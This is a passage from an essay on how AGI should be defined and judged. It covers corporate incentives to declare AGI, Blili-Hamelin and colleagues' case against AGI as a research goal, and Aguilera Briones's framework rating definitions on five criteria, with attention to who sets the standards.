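Self-interest justifies checking the claims but doesn't justify rejecting them. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's revenue share would have ended if the panel had agreed. That clause was gone when Brockman spoke, so his remarks couldn't cost Microsoft anything. But Narayanan and Kapoor list other reasons for a company to declare AGI, including its valuation, market share and ability to hire. Aguilera Briones observes that a company may want AGI to seem close when it is raising money and distant when it is facing regulation. A stated test would let outsiders check the claim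 whatever the speaker's motives.

### Giving up the goal or agreeing on a yardstick

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give up AGI as the field's overall goal. They think a shared word makes people believe they agree on a goal when they don't, and that vague goals lead to experiments that can't prove anyone wrong. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and complain that researchers use the word to put off deciding what a tool is for.

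Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to who chooses the goal and why. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence is partly a political and ethical choice, even when it looks technical. Rewards such as profit or a top benchmark score can make a goal popular even if it isn't worthwhile. And because AGI projects need enormous computing power, a few companies make most of the decisions, with little input from other disciplines or the people affected. They recommend setting specific goals, pursuing many of them at once and including more people in choosing them.

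They acknowledge the objection that better definitions would solve these problems, and credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. But they argue that people usually want AGI to be a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

Defenders of a shared standard can accept most of this. Companies and journalists will keep using the term AGI whatever researchers do, and without a public standard, people will believe whoever makes the most forceful claim. With one, a reporter could have asked Brockman which level Astra had reached, on which tasks and compared with whom. Forecasters could settle their questions, and governments could prepare for a level before AI reached it. SAE's levels already do something similar for claims about self-driving cars.

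A measure can also be useful without being a goal. Doctors measure blood pressure without trying to make it as high or as low as possible. In AI, though, measures tend to become targets, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect this has happened even to ARC-AGI, which Chollet designed to resist it. Their argument is stronger against a single score that companies can compete to maximise than against a set of separate results, from which people with different goals can pick the ones they care about.

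### Judging the definitions and their authors

Aguilera Briones's framework rates definitions of AGI on how well they would settle a public dispute. It has five criteria: a clear test, breadth, a stated position on autonomy, a precise comparison group and stability over time. It rates a definition low, partial or high on each criterion and gives no total score.

| Type of definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability | Verdict on the arrival claim |
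|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Can pass |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Fails |
| AGI score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Fails |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Fails |

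The arrival claim in the last column is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the first type of definition can support this claim, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under the economic definition, the claim remains undecided without evidence that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. The AGI score also uses a well-educated adult for comparison, but it requires a system to match that adult across all ten components, and the arrival claim omits this requirement.

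Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether others would give the same ratings. They might well differ. For example, the AGI score is rated "high" for having a clear test, although parts of it depend on the grader's judgement. The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. The verdict under Chollet's definition relied on low scores on ARC-AGI-2, which GPT-6.2 has since nearly solved, so that column needs redoing with current systems.

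Separately from the ratings, the framework records who wrote a definition, who gains from the result, who certifies a pass, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. DeepMind, for example, published the Levels of AGI openly, but the choice of benchmarks and any future changes remain closely tied to the company. Huxiu objects that the people who set the standard are also the ones being tested. That is true of OpenAI and DeepMind, but not of the OECD or of the user who wrote the Metaculus question.

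How independent a definition needs to be depends on who is bound by it. OpenAI and Microsoft could choose almost any test for their own contract, and they rewrote it when it no longer suited them. Countries that adopt someone else's threshold in their laws have no such power over it. Aguilera Briones focuses mainly on Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its AI investment. These countries are unlikely to write the standards that everyone else uses, but they could employ experts to test systems against an imported definition, refuse changes that don't suit them and seek seats on standards bodies. All of this would cost far less than building a leading model. Aguilera Briones researches this kind of independence and admits a professional interest in governments taking the advice.
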